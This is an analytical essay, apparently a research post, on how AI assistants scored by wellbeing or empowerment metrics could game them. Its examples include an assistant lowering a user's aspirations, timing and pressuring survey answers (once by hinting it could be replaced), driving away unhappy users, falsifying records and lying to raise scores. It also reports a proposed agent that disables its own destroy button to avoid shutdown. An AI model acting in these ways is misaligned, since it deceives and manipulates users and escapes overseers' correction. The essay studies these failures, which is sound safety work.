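where *life* is how good her circumstances are and *aspiration* is how good she thinks they should be. With a life of 6 and an aspiration of 5, she scores 6. If the assistant helps her find a day job and agree a repayment plan, her life might rise by 2, and she would score 5 + (8 − 5) = 8. If it persuades her that people in her position expect too much, her aspiration might fall by 2, and she would score 5 + (6 − 3) = 8.

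Her score can even rise while her life gets worse. If her life falls to 5 and her aspiration to 1, she scores 9. Real help can lower the score. Suppose the assistant tells her about jobs she had never thought of, and her aspiration rises to 7 before anything else changes. She then scores 4. If she gets one of those jobs and her life rises to 8, she scores 6, which is where she started. A company that looked only at her scores would conclude that the assistant had achieved nothing.

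Lowering Ruth's aspiration may also take less effort than improving her life. If it takes twenty conversations to improve her life by one point but only two to lower her aspiration by one, persuasion yields ten times as much reward per conversation. These numbers are invented, but a gap in that direction is plausible because talking is most of what a chat assistant can do.

Hibbard later accepted an objection of this kind. By 2008 he had refined his target to "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that an AI would maximise its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy, and said that this admission made the smiley-face dispute moot. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he reasoned that an AI will lie to people or manipulate them only if doing so increases its utility, so he looked for protection in the choice of utility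 function.

A life satisfaction score can rise because a person judges the same life differently. The forum post *What we talk about when we talk about life satisfaction* suggests that in practice a 10 out of 10 means the best a person's life could be, judging by how it has gone so far and by lives much like it. A commenter cites the married Soviet spies in the television series *The Americans*. They live in the same house under the same strain, but the wife believes in the mission and might rate her life 9, while the husband thinks he has wasted his life and might rate it 1. An AI assistant that converted him to her view could add eight points to his score without changing how they live.

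Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that have shrunk to fit what a person can get. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, because the fox doesn't choose the change and isn't aware of it. Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty, with little hope of improvement, often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure based on their satisfaction understates how badly off they are. He cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent. Sen thought the gap arose because the widows had grown used to expecting less, rather than because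 they were so much healthier.

In Elster's and Sen's cases people adapt to a lack of options. Ruth's options would be as good as before, and only her opinion of them would have changed. (Accounts of freedom have their own difficulty with wants that someone else has reshaped.)

A hedonist can again reply that if Ruth is less frustrated, she is better off. Some lowered aspirations do help people, as when a perfectionist learns to tolerate mistakes or someone with an incurable illness stops waiting for a cure. Elster's distinction applies here, because those people can usually say what they gave up and why, whereas Ruth would probably just think she had become more realistic. At most, she might notice that she had stopped looking at job advertisements. Researchers have ways to test whether a person's scale has shifted, but they can't tell from the score alone.

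### Making the person care about the score

An assistant can also show Ruth her score and get her to pursue it. Nguyen (2024) describes this process in *Value Capture*. Someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters a setting that offers an explicit version of those values, usually simplified or expressed as a number. That version comes to dominate their reasoning, and they don't adapt it to their own circumstances. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that being near a technology can have this effect, as can belonging to an institution.

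Nguyen opens with a couple on a long European holiday with a friend. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits, and they cancelled dinners to meet their daily targets. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

Ruth's assistant might congratulate her on reaching a score of 21, draw her a graph and suggest aiming for 25. She might then put off a difficult conversation with her brother because it would lower that month's score, or choose 6 instead of 5 on a statement because she wants to see the line go up. In the other forms the assistant changes Ruth or the measurement, but here Ruth mostly raises the score herself.

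The research that Nguyen relies on suggests that the effect can be strong. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools and their applicants responded to the rankings in *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, students often chose between schools with different missions, which made many of them think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most students in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder studied seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked school. The schools changed too, but they lost donations and applicants when they fell in the rankings, so incentives may explain their behaviour. The United Nations' Human Development Index is a clearer example. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments became deeply invested in their positions on the index, although no concrete reward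 depended on them and the accompanying report warned that the index was a gross simplification.

People often welcome value capture. They buy step counters because they know the number will motivate them, and it seems to make them walk more. Nguyen's definition of value capture also excludes cases where a person stays in control of how they use the number. Someone might follow their step count for a few months, then ask whether they feel any better and stop tracking it if they don't. Ruth could use her score in that way.

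Ruth might find it hard to tell that she had stopped doing so. In the holiday example, it was the friend who noticed. Nguyen uses the term "application capture" for cases where a person keeps describing their values in the same words while basing their daily decisions on the number. Ruth would still sincerely say that friends matter to her.

### Timing the question and influencing the answer

An assistant that decides when to ask people how they feel can wait until they feel good. Suppose Ruth's mood is 3 out of 10 during half of her waking hours and 7 during the other half. Asking her at random times would give an average of 5, but asking only during the better hours would give 7.

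The evidence is weaker for questions about life as a whole. Schwarz and Clore reported in 1983 that people who answered the telephone on sunny days rated their lives higher than people who answered on rainy days. But in 2013, Lucas and Lawless compared about a million Americans' answers with the weather and found no reliable effect. The later result doesn't rule out a gain from timing, because an assistant would know far more about Ruth's circumstances than what the weather was like, such as whether she had just been paid, but it suggests that the gain might be small. Ruth could also notice that the questions always came after good news.

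The assistant can also influence Ruth's answer directly. If she is about to rate a statement 3 out of 7, it might remind her that she was proud of herself last week, or tell her that most people in her position choose 5. It might mention that the company could replace it if scores are low, and Ruth, who has grown fond of it, might give a higher score. She would be more likely to notice this than any of the earlier changes, because she would know she was giving the assistant a different answer than she would give her brother.

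Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) centres its forecast about society on the gap between improving someone's reported life satisfaction and "actually helping me live a good life". It argues that trial and error suits only goals that are easy to measure over short periods. A campaigner can use it to find out what makes Bob vote for Alice, but not to help Bob work out whether he should. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search through far more strategies.

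In one of the essay's examples, law enforcement is judged by the number of complaints and by how safe people say they feel, and it eventually scores well by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. People can correct such problems for a time by improving the measures, but Christiano expects this work to become too complicated for them, so they hand it to systems that also pursue something easy to measure. There may be no point in his story at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, whereas in Bostrom's the AI changes its behaviour at a particular moment. Christiano offers an argument but no data, and he accepts that people really would get richer for a while.

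### Losing unhappy people and altering the record

Hibbard's original article warned that a machine that maximised average human happiness might be rewarded for causing the deaths of unhappy people. A chat assistant could be rewarded if unhappy users just stopped answering questions about their wellbeing, because the average would rise without them.

Suppose 900 users score 24 and 100 score 10, for a mean of 22.6. If half of the unhappy users leave, the mean rises to about 23.3. To get the same increase by helping people, the assistant would have to raise the scores of all 100 unhappy users by more than 6 points each. It could drive unhappy users away by giving slow, dull replies to anyone who complains, or by encouraging them to try another service. This might not look suspicious, because sending people elsewhere is sometimes right, for instance when someone needs a doctor. The remaining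 users would not notice, and those who left would no longer be surveyed.

Hibbard's remedy was to imitate a mother who values each child and gives the most attention where it is most needed. But if a company gives unhappy users more weight in the average, the average rises more when they leave. In the example, counting each of them twice would increase the rise from about 0.7 points to about 1.15. Keeping a departed user's last score in the average would work better, because the assistant could then not raise the average by losing unhappy users.

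The assistant can alter the record only if it has access to it, and a company might grant that access without thinking of it as a risk. Many people would rather chat than fill in a form, so the assistant might ask Ruth about her life and enter the numbers itself. If she says "fine, I suppose", it has to choose a number, and training would favour assistants that chose high ones. Her score could rise while her life, feelings and words stayed the same, and she could find out only by seeing the form.

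### Which of these count as gaming?

| Form | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the feeling | A gain if it lasts | A gain if she wanted the feeling itself | A gain in pleasure, if pleasure is on the list |
| Lowering aspirations | A gain if she feels better | A gain by her new desires, perhaps not by informed ones | No gain in itself |
| Making her care about the score | A gain if she enjoys pursuing it | A gain by her new desires, perhaps not by informed ones | No gain in itself |
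| Timing, influenced answers, lost respondents, altered records | No gain | No gain | No gain |

A company can rule out everything in the last row without settling any philosophical dispute. It can't do that for the other rows, so before it sees the results, it needs to say which account of wellbeing it is using. Otherwise it could always find an account afterwards on which the increase was real.

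Value capture raises the same problem for desire theories as Parfit's addict does. On the simplest version of the theory, an assistant could make Ruth's life better by persuading her to care about a number for its own sake and then falsifying it.

### Satisfied patients

Doctors and hospitals have long been scored on how satisfied their patients are. Since 2012, Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, has based part of what it pays hospitals on patients' survey answers.

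*The Cost of Satisfaction*, a study by Fenton and colleagues, used national survey data on 51,946 adults from 2000 to 2007. Compared with the least satisfied quarter of patients, the most satisfied quarter had 8.8% higher health spending and 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. They were also 26% more likely to die during the follow-up period (95% confidence interval: 5% to 53%). One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to drugs and tests that don't help them.

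The study doesn't establish that explanation, because illness could cause both the satisfaction and the deaths. People who are seriously ill see their doctors more often and may be more grateful to them. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic disease and for how patients rated their own health, and the association grew stronger when they left out the sickest patients, but they couldn't fully measure how ill people were. However, a 2013 review of 55 studies by Doyle and colleagues found that better patient experience generally went together with safer and more effective care.

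The study also can't show what happens when satisfaction scores become targets. Its data come from before Medicare began tying payments to the scores, so they can show at most that satisfied patients are not always healthier. To find out whether rewarding the scores harmed anyone, researchers would need to compare patients' health before and after the payments began, or between hospitals that had more and less money at stake. From 2018, Medicare dropped the survey's pain questions from the payment formula because doctors felt pressure to prescribe opioids, although it knew of no study that linked the scores to prescribing.

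## How could a formula for human freedom be gamed?

If a company scores an assistant by a formula for freedom instead of by people's answers, the assistant can raise its score by giving people options that add a lot to the score but are worth little. It can also change the list or model of options that the formula relies on.

### Counting options

The simplest formula is the number of options a person has. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) gave it a surprisingly good defence in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. They started from three plausible conditions for ranking sets of options by freedom. First, sets with only one option all offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice. Second, two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. Third, adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom. They proved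 that any ranking that meets all three conditions must depend only on the number of options, a rule they called a "naive principle".

The proof starts from the premise that a set containing only a nursing job offers the same freedom as a set containing only a bakery job. If a driving job is added to both, the two pairs must also offer the same freedom. Repeating this step shows that swapping one option for another never changes the amount of freedom, so only the number of options matters.

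An obvious objection to this measure is that it counts trivial options. Suppose Ruth can choose between two day jobs, and her assistant offers her forty colour schemes for its chat window. She now has 42 options, so by this measure losing both jobs would reduce her freedom by less than 5%. The condition to doubt is the one about adding options, because it ignores how similar the options are. A second shade of blue adds very little if she already has the first.

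A formula could instead take account of what people might prefer. *Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster, 2010) describes an approach that ranks sets of options using a collection of possible preferences. Depending on the collection, this approach can give every option the same intrinsic value, which is the counting rule, or give no value to the options a person doesn't choose. Under the second rule, an assistant couldn't raise Ruth's score by adding colour schemes, but it could remove every job except the one she would have taken, and her score would stay the same.

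### Empowerment

*Empowerment* treats actions that lead to the same result as one option. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure for any agent, from a bacterium looking for sugar to a person with money. In the version that most later work uses,

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*′),

where *A* is what the agent does and *S*′ is the state of the world some steps later. *I* is the mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could mix its actions. Information theorists call this maximum the *channel capacity*, and they use the same quantity to work out how much a telephone line can carry.

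If an agent has *k* actions and each is certain to lead to a different state, its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits. A choice between two careers gives Ruth 1 bit. Forty buttons that all open the same page give her 0 bits. A choice between two job applications also gives her 0 bits if the employer will decide by coin toss whichever one she sends.

Trivial options still count as long as their results differ. A panel that lets Ruth light any one of 64 lamps at a time gives her 6 bits. (If each lamp had its own switch, the panel would give her 64.) An assistant could install the panel, take away her choice of career, which counts for 1 bit, and report a gain of 5 bits.

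Klyubin and colleagues' original definition used the agent's later observations instead of the state of the world. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways to exploit this in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). In a world made of text, a command that echoes whatever the agent types gives the agent almost complete control over what it sees next. In a three-dimensional world, a mirror has a similar effect. A chat window that repeated Ruth's messages back to her would therefore score very well, since twenty letters typed at will can carry about 94 bits, but it wouldn't change her life.

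Cannell recommends using later states because an echo or a reflection changes only a small part of the world. But channel capacity also counts actions that an agent could never work out how to take. He notes that typing the right string of characters into the internet today would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation treats that money as available to everyone. An assistant could exploit this by giving Ruth options protected by passwords she will never guess.

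The maximum is hard to compute, so researchers who train assistants often leave it out. They instead use the mutual information between the actions a person tends to take and later states, which they call *effective empowerment*. This version depends on how decided the person is. If Ruth would take the nursing job nine times out of ten, a choice between two jobs gives her only 0.47 bits. If she were equally likely to take either, it would give her 1 bit. An assistant could therefore raise her score by making her doubt a decision she had already made.

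### Counting the goals a person can reach

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure based on the goals a person could reach and calculates it in five steps.

1. List the goals a person might have. Each goal is a set of states of the world in which the person would have got what they wanted. The AI doesn't try to learn which of these goals the person really has.
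2. For each goal, estimate *C*, the probability that the person would reach it if they wanted it, with a discount for delay. The estimate relies on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, and on what the AI itself will do.
3. Combine the goals into one person's power, *I* = log<sub>2</sub> Σ *C*<sup>ζ</sup>. Setting ζ above 1 favours goals that the person can reach reliably. With ζ = 2, two certain goals give log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1) = 1 bit, while four goals with an even chance each give log<sub>2</sub>(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.
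4. Combine people into *P* = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ 2<sup>−ξ*I*</sup>, where ξ sets how strongly the formula favours those with the least power.
5. Combine the present with possible futures into a long-term score, which is higher when people's power is steady and certain.

The fourth step prevents some trades between people. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, so that *P* = 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, no increase in the other's power can bring *P* back up to 0.

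A person who can reach any of *k* goals for certain has log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, which is also their channel capacity. The two measures separate when people make mistakes. Suppose Ruth faces a menu of *k* options, each of which fulfils a different goal, and she picks the one she wants with probability

*e*<sup>β</sup> / (*e*<sup>β</sup> + *k* − 1),

where a higher β means that she chooses more accurately. Leaving out the discount for delay, Heitzig and Potham show that the best menu has about (*e*<sup>β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this comes to 6.4.

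| Options on the menu | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Power by attainable goals (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 | 6.6 |

(The score can fall below zero here because the only goals on the list are the outcomes of the menu, and Ruth has reached none of them when she starts to choose.)

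An AI that maximised channel capacity would keep adding options for as long as it could. One that used the goal-based measure would stop at about six options and would sometimes ask Ruth to confirm an order. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay carries a 1% penalty, so the AI does best by asking once before it acts.

### What such an agent might still do

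Heitzig and Potham suspect, without a formal proof, that an AI with their objective might give people false beliefs about each other. Suppose two neighbours would both gain from sharing childcare, but each expects the other to let them down. The AI could tell each of them that the other has already agreed. If both then join in, they can reach more goals than before, and the AI's score rises. The neighbours really do have more options, and the AI hasn't tampered with the measure, but it raised its score by lying. To discourage this, Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty on the gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI's model predicts.

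They also expect the AI to protect itself. In their example, a person has one button that pauses the AI and another that destroys it, and the AI can disable either. For most settings, the AI disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently remove the power that people gain from its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to press that button often or its help is worth a great deal. When a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without, the AI leaves the pause button on only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11. Their approximation implies that if the help were worth 20 bits instead of 10, the threshold would be about 1 in 20.

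People who had come to depend on the AI would therefore find it harder to switch off. As one remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it may break down or become corrupted, which would lower the value it assigns to people's dependence on it. They also say it isn't clear that such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases their measure of human power. Republicans would disagree, because if the AI decides whether people may switch it off, they are subject to its will, however many goals it helps them reach.

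The measure also depends on the AI's model of people. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model, and with it "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. For example, if the AI modelled Ruth with β = 5 instead of β = 2, it would predict that she would pick the right option from a menu of 100 about 60% of the time, and her calculated power would rise from −1.05 bits to 5.2 bits. The menu would be the same, and Ruth would still pick the right option 7% of the time.

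The list of goals is another weak point, because whoever writes it may divide some kinds of goal more finely than others. Suppose the list has two goals for Ruth's career and 64 for the lamps on her panel, and she can reach each of them with certainty. Her power is log<sub>2</sub> 66, or 6.04 bits. If she loses both careers, it falls to 6 bits. Heitzig and Potham consider replacing the list with a rule that every state in the AI's model counts as a possible goal. This would stop anyone adding goals to the list, but someone would still have to decide how finely the model describes careers and lamps.

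So far the case for and against this measure rests on toy models and argument. Its designers call for independent attempts to break it.

### Maximising softly

Because of these risks, Heitzig and Potham want an AI to choose its actions randomly, favoring those with higher scores, rather than always take the one with the highest score. The probability of each action should be proportional to 2<sup>β<sub>r</sub>*Q*</sup>, where *Q* is the long-term human power, in bits, that the AI expects the action to bring. An action that scores one bit higher is twice as likely if β<sub>r</sub> = 1, and 1,024 times as likely if β<sub>r</sub> = 10.

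They give two reasons for keeping β<sub>r</sub> moderate. The AI's model may be wrong, so an action may only seem to empower people. The measure will also almost certainly miss some subtle aspects of power, which full maximisation could push to undesirable extremes. An earlier version of their proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), listed avoiding over-optimisation as a design requirement.

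Soft maximisation resembles the penalty on departing from a baseline, with β<sub>r</sub> in the role of 1/λ. But the penalty kept an assistant close to behaviour that people had already seen, while the soft rule has no such baseline and treats all available actions alike before their scores are applied. If most of the actions open to an AI are hacks, it will mostly choose hacks even under a very soft rule.

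Suppose the AI can offer Ruth either six options or a hundred, and it considers only her power at that moment. With β<sub>r</sub> = 1 and an accurate model of her (β = 2), it would offer the short menu more than four times as often as the long one. If it wrongly assumed β = 5, it would offer the long menu more than six times as often as the short one. With the same wrong assumption and β<sub>r</sub> = 3, it would offer the long menu about 260 times as often. A softer rule (a lower β<sub>r</sub>) therefore makes the mistake less frequent, but the AI would still prefer the wrong menu.

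### Taking power from someone else

An assistant can increase one person's power by reducing another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This gives the manager more flexibility and the rest of the team less, although the assistant has no goal of harming them.

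To study this, Yang and colleagues built simulated worlds on a five-by-five grid. Each contains walls, boxes and three agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each head for a goal square by the best path they can find, and when one of them arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. Neither can walk through boxes, but the assistant can move the boxes.

The researchers trained the assistant in two ways. One version maximised the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps. The other inferred the user's goal and helped with that. Neither received any reward for the bystander's power. After training, the researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than it would have been beside an assistant that acted at random.

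They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The percentages show how often the bystander lost power.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

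The range of 27% to 96% covers two objectives. With the empowerment formula, the rates ran from 27% to 56%, and the 96% came from the assistant that inferred goals. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment formula already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so freezing the bystander brought less benefit. For the two assistants that could only move boxes next to them, the difference between the objectives was not statistically significant.

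These rates measure how often bystanders lost power, but not how much they lost. The definition counts any fall, however small, and the researchers estimated empowerment by sampling, so I would put more weight on the 96% than on the rates near one half.

The layouts with the largest losses show how it happened. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved it because the user didn't need that corner. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

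Including the bystander in the objective helps, but it leaves the user worse off. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues took 106 layouts in which the assistant had reduced the bystander's power, and trained it on the sum of both people's empowerment instead. The bystander's power rose in 52% of the layouts, with no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Weighting the two people equally was also an arbitrary choice. The goal-based measure would give more weight to whoever has less power, which seems a better rule for the bystander in the corner. Someone still has to decide whose power to include, though, and a company that sells an assistant to the manager has little reason to include the rest of the team.

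### Treating a means as an end

An AI that values options for their own sake may never let people use them, even though options are valuable partly because of what people do with them.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much harm this kind of mistake can do, using an example with three states. An ordinary state gives a reward of 0, a stepping stone gives −1, and the goal gives a large reward, such as 20. The agent can reach the goal only through the stepping stone. After reaching the goal, it returns to the ordinary state, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can move to the stepping stone again.

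Suppose each attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeds one time in 100. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the stepping stone a reward of +1 instead of −1, because it leads somewhere good. A full round earns 21 by this proxy, or about 0.21 per step, but an agent that stays on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy will stay there forever, and its true reward will be −1 per step, the worst possible result.

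Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can have the same effect if the goal is hard to revisit and the stepping stone is easy to stay on. They point to an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder towards a key and then stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking patients to resist a compulsion for one minute and never builds up to the longer periods that would cure them.

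The paper's argument is easy to apply to freedom, though freedom isn't its subject. If Ruth has six job offers, she has 2.6 bits of choice among them. Once she accepts one and the others lapse, she has zero bits. If a company rewarded an AI assistant for the options she has at each moment, the assistant would get the most reward if she kept all six employers waiting. It would also get more reward if she saved money and never spent it.

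Something like this has already happened in a simple game. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Du and colleagues trained a copilot to help people land a simulated spacecraft, with a reward that included the pilot's empowerment. A commenter on Cannell's post points out that when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. Hovering scores higher on empowerment than landing because a craft in the air can still go in many directions.

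The goal-based measure has some protection against this, because a goal counts only to the extent that the person would reach it. If the AI never carried out an order, the goals that depended on the order would contribute nothing. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect their agent to delay an irreversible step but eventually obey.

### Is empowerment nearly immune to Goodhart's law?

Cannell has claimed that empowerment is about as hard to game as any objective could be. His argument starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as knowledge, money and health. The further ahead an agent plans, the more the best plans for different goals resemble each other, at least in their early stages. An AI that increased people's power would therefore help them with almost any long-term goal, without having to know what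 the goal was. If he is right, an AI could optimize this proxy very hard and still help people achieve their goals.

An assistant that helped Ruth out of debt would be useful to her whether she then wanted to train as a nurse or open a café, and it wouldn't have to guess which. But at some point Ruth has to spend money on one of these plans, and an AI that maximised her power would go on saving it. People also give up options on purpose. Commenters on the post give the examples of a tourist who takes a submarine trip and a protester who volunteers to be tied to a tree.

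Cannell largely accepts this for short-term pleasures, which he says is why his title includes the word "almost". He would use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. He also replies that the spacecraft game is too short for his argument to apply. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years of work to do after landing, a copilot that looked far enough ahead would land. That seems right about the game, but the result then depends on someone choosing how far ahead the AI looks. The copilot hovers if the horizon is too short, and Ruth never spends anything if it is too long. Human life is also limited, so Ruth can't plan for the indefinitely distant future in which the convergence would be complete. Cannell answers that people may eventually upload their minds and stop dying, but that doesn't help anyone who has to choose a reward now.

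Another commenter points out that an AI could manipulate what people want. It could spend Monday earning money for someone or brainwashing them to care more about getting rich. Both might leave the person with more power from Tuesday onwards. Cannell thinks that a very capable AI would find it easier to earn the money. He may be right, but the formula itself does not distinguish between the two methods.

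The claim of near-immunity is too strong even if an AI could calculate channel capacity exactly, with a perfect model of the world, instead of estimating it. Ruth's panel of lamps would still give her more bits than her choice of career, a menu of 100 options would still score higher than a menu of six, and a password she could never guess would still count as something she could type. An AI that maximised only her power could also still take power from the people around her.

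The formula can also fail because an AI has to estimate its value. The AI may look only a few steps ahead or overestimate people's ability to choose. Cannell accepts that any practical system will have to approximate, but he expects developers to avoid bad approximations because these would hamper a selfish AI as much as a helpful one. I doubt the two cases are that similar. If an AI overestimates its own power, its plans fail and it has a chance to correct the error. But if it overestimates Ruth's power, the plans that fail are hers, and the formula doesn't measure how they turned out.

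## How could people keep their options and still lose control?

Ruth could keep all her options and still lose control if someone else gained the power to close them, or if an assistant started deciding which ones she took. A company could miss either change even if it counted her options correctly.

### Doors and doorkeepers

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that a prisoner doesn't become free by ceasing to want to leave. If freedom meant only that nothing blocks what you want, you could become freer by wanting less. Berlin pointed out that a tyrant could then liberate his subjects by conditioning them to like the life he had designed for them. He therefore counted every option as part of a person's freedom, whether or not the person wants it.

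Philip Pettit, a republican philosopher, thinks Berlin should have gone further. His article *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011) compares three views by imagining options as doors. For Thomas Hobbes, a choice is free if the door you prefer is open. For Berlin, every door must be open. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper with the power to close one. Berlin argued that a prisoner can't free himself by learning to like his cell, and Pettit argues similarly that he can't free himself by charming the guard.

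The parallel isn't perfect, because a prisoner can get the door opened by charming the guard but not by resigning himself to staying inside. A follower of Berlin can say that the charming prisoner is freer as long as the guard stays charmed. Pettit sees him as being in the same position as a slave who keeps his master pleased.

Ruth would get different scores under the three views. Suppose her manager assigns the day and night shifts, and she wants to work days.

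| Situation | Wants that nobody blocks | Open options | Open options that nobody can close |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager keeps her on nights | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| The assistant persuades her to prefer nights | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| The assistant writes messages that charm the manager into offering her either shift | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| A new contract gives her the right to either shift | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

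If a company rewarded the assistant for unblocked wants, the assistant would get as much reward for persuading Ruth as for getting her the contract. If the company rewarded open options instead, the assistant would get nothing for persuading her, but it would still get as much for charming the manager as for getting her the contract. Only the last column separates the contract from everything else. That column would also be the right one to check if the assistant itself came to control Ruth's options. Once her job applications, bank payments and diary all go through one company's software, she keeps her options only as long as that company allows it.

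Even the last column doesn't show who chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* contrasts having many doors open with going through the right doors for the right reasons. Ruth could have a contractual right to either shift and still always take the one the assistant picks. The company might try to detect this by asking her whether she feels free to choose.

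### Feeling free

Magicians can make someone pick a particular card and leave them feeling that they chose it freely. Olson, Amlani and colleagues tested one such trick in *Influencing choice without awareness* (2015), on university campuses and in the streets of Vancouver. Olson, a professional magician, flipped through a deck in about half a second and asked each person to choose a card by glancing at it. He let one card show for longer than the others, so it was probably the only one they could see clearly.

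Of the 105 people in the analysis, 103 chose that card, including the 8% who named its twin of the same value and colour, which Olson had removed from the deck. When he asked whether they had felt free to choose any card, 91% of the 103 said yes. He also asked 61 of them why they had chosen it. About half had no reason, and 19 said that it was the only card they had seen clearly or that it stood out, which was more or less right. The other ten invented an explanation. Eight of those said that the card had a bright colour, even when it was black.

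People may still feel they chose freely even when they notice the influence. In a second study, 43 students chose cards from rapid sequences on a computer. Each sequence showed one card about three times as long as the rest. Afterwards, 60% said they had noticed this and 66% said they had a free choice, so at least a quarter said both.

Nothing was at stake in these experiments, and few people have any reason to prefer one playing card to another. The experiments show that people can feel free under an influence that nearly always works, but they don't show that people could be steered as easily when choosing a job. Some participants also said they had felt nervous and pressured, which may have made them more compliant, although the results were much the same when Olson dressed and behaved more casually.

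Experiments on *choice blindness* began with *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). People looked at pairs of faces and chose the more attractive one, so they had a preference of their own. The experimenter had hidden a second card with the opposite face behind each visible one, and could therefore hand over the face the person had just rejected (Lund University, *Choice Blindness summary*, 2011). Many people didn't notice the swap and went on to explain why they had chosen that face. Their explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces they really had chosen, according to the British Psychological Society, and the lead researcher said later interviews ruled out mere politeness.

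In a later version with jam and tea, people detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit. Ruth would surely notice if she applied for a nursing job and was given one in a bakery. But if an assistant sorts fifty job advertisements and shows her three, its influence is more like the magician's. She could sincerely say that she chose freely among the three and give her reasons.

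A high score for felt freedom is therefore weak evidence that people are in control, especially if an AI has learned which kinds of influence don't make people feel less free.

### An adviser that can only talk

One old proposal in AI safety is to let a powerful system only answer questions. Researchers call such a system an *oracle*, and it seems safe because people can always ignore its answers. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that people can ignore a single answer but may lose that ability over a long relationship. For example, people who ask an assistant for driving directions find that it is usually right and stop checking. A year later, they still want to reach the same places and the same roads are open, but they follow every direction and couldn't find the way alone.

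Oberman's model represents reliance as a number ε between 0 and 1. In each round, the person does what the message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the message builds new reliance. Because of the factor 1 − ε, each message adds less reliance as less independent behaviour remains. A flattering or engaging message might have a high η, while a plain answer might have an η of zero.

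With η = 0.1, δ = 0.02 and a start at zero, reliance is 0.10 after one round, 0.188 after two and about 0.60 after ten. It approaches η/(η + δ), or 0.83, where as much reliance fades each round as the message adds. Reliance fades more slowly than it builds. If the messages stopped building it after the tenth round, it would take about 34 more rounds to fall from 0.60 to 0.30.

Oberman defines a person's power as what they can guarantee for themselves, whatever the adviser says:

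*W*<sub>u</sub>(*x*, ε) = max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>σ</sub> *V*<sub>u</sub>.

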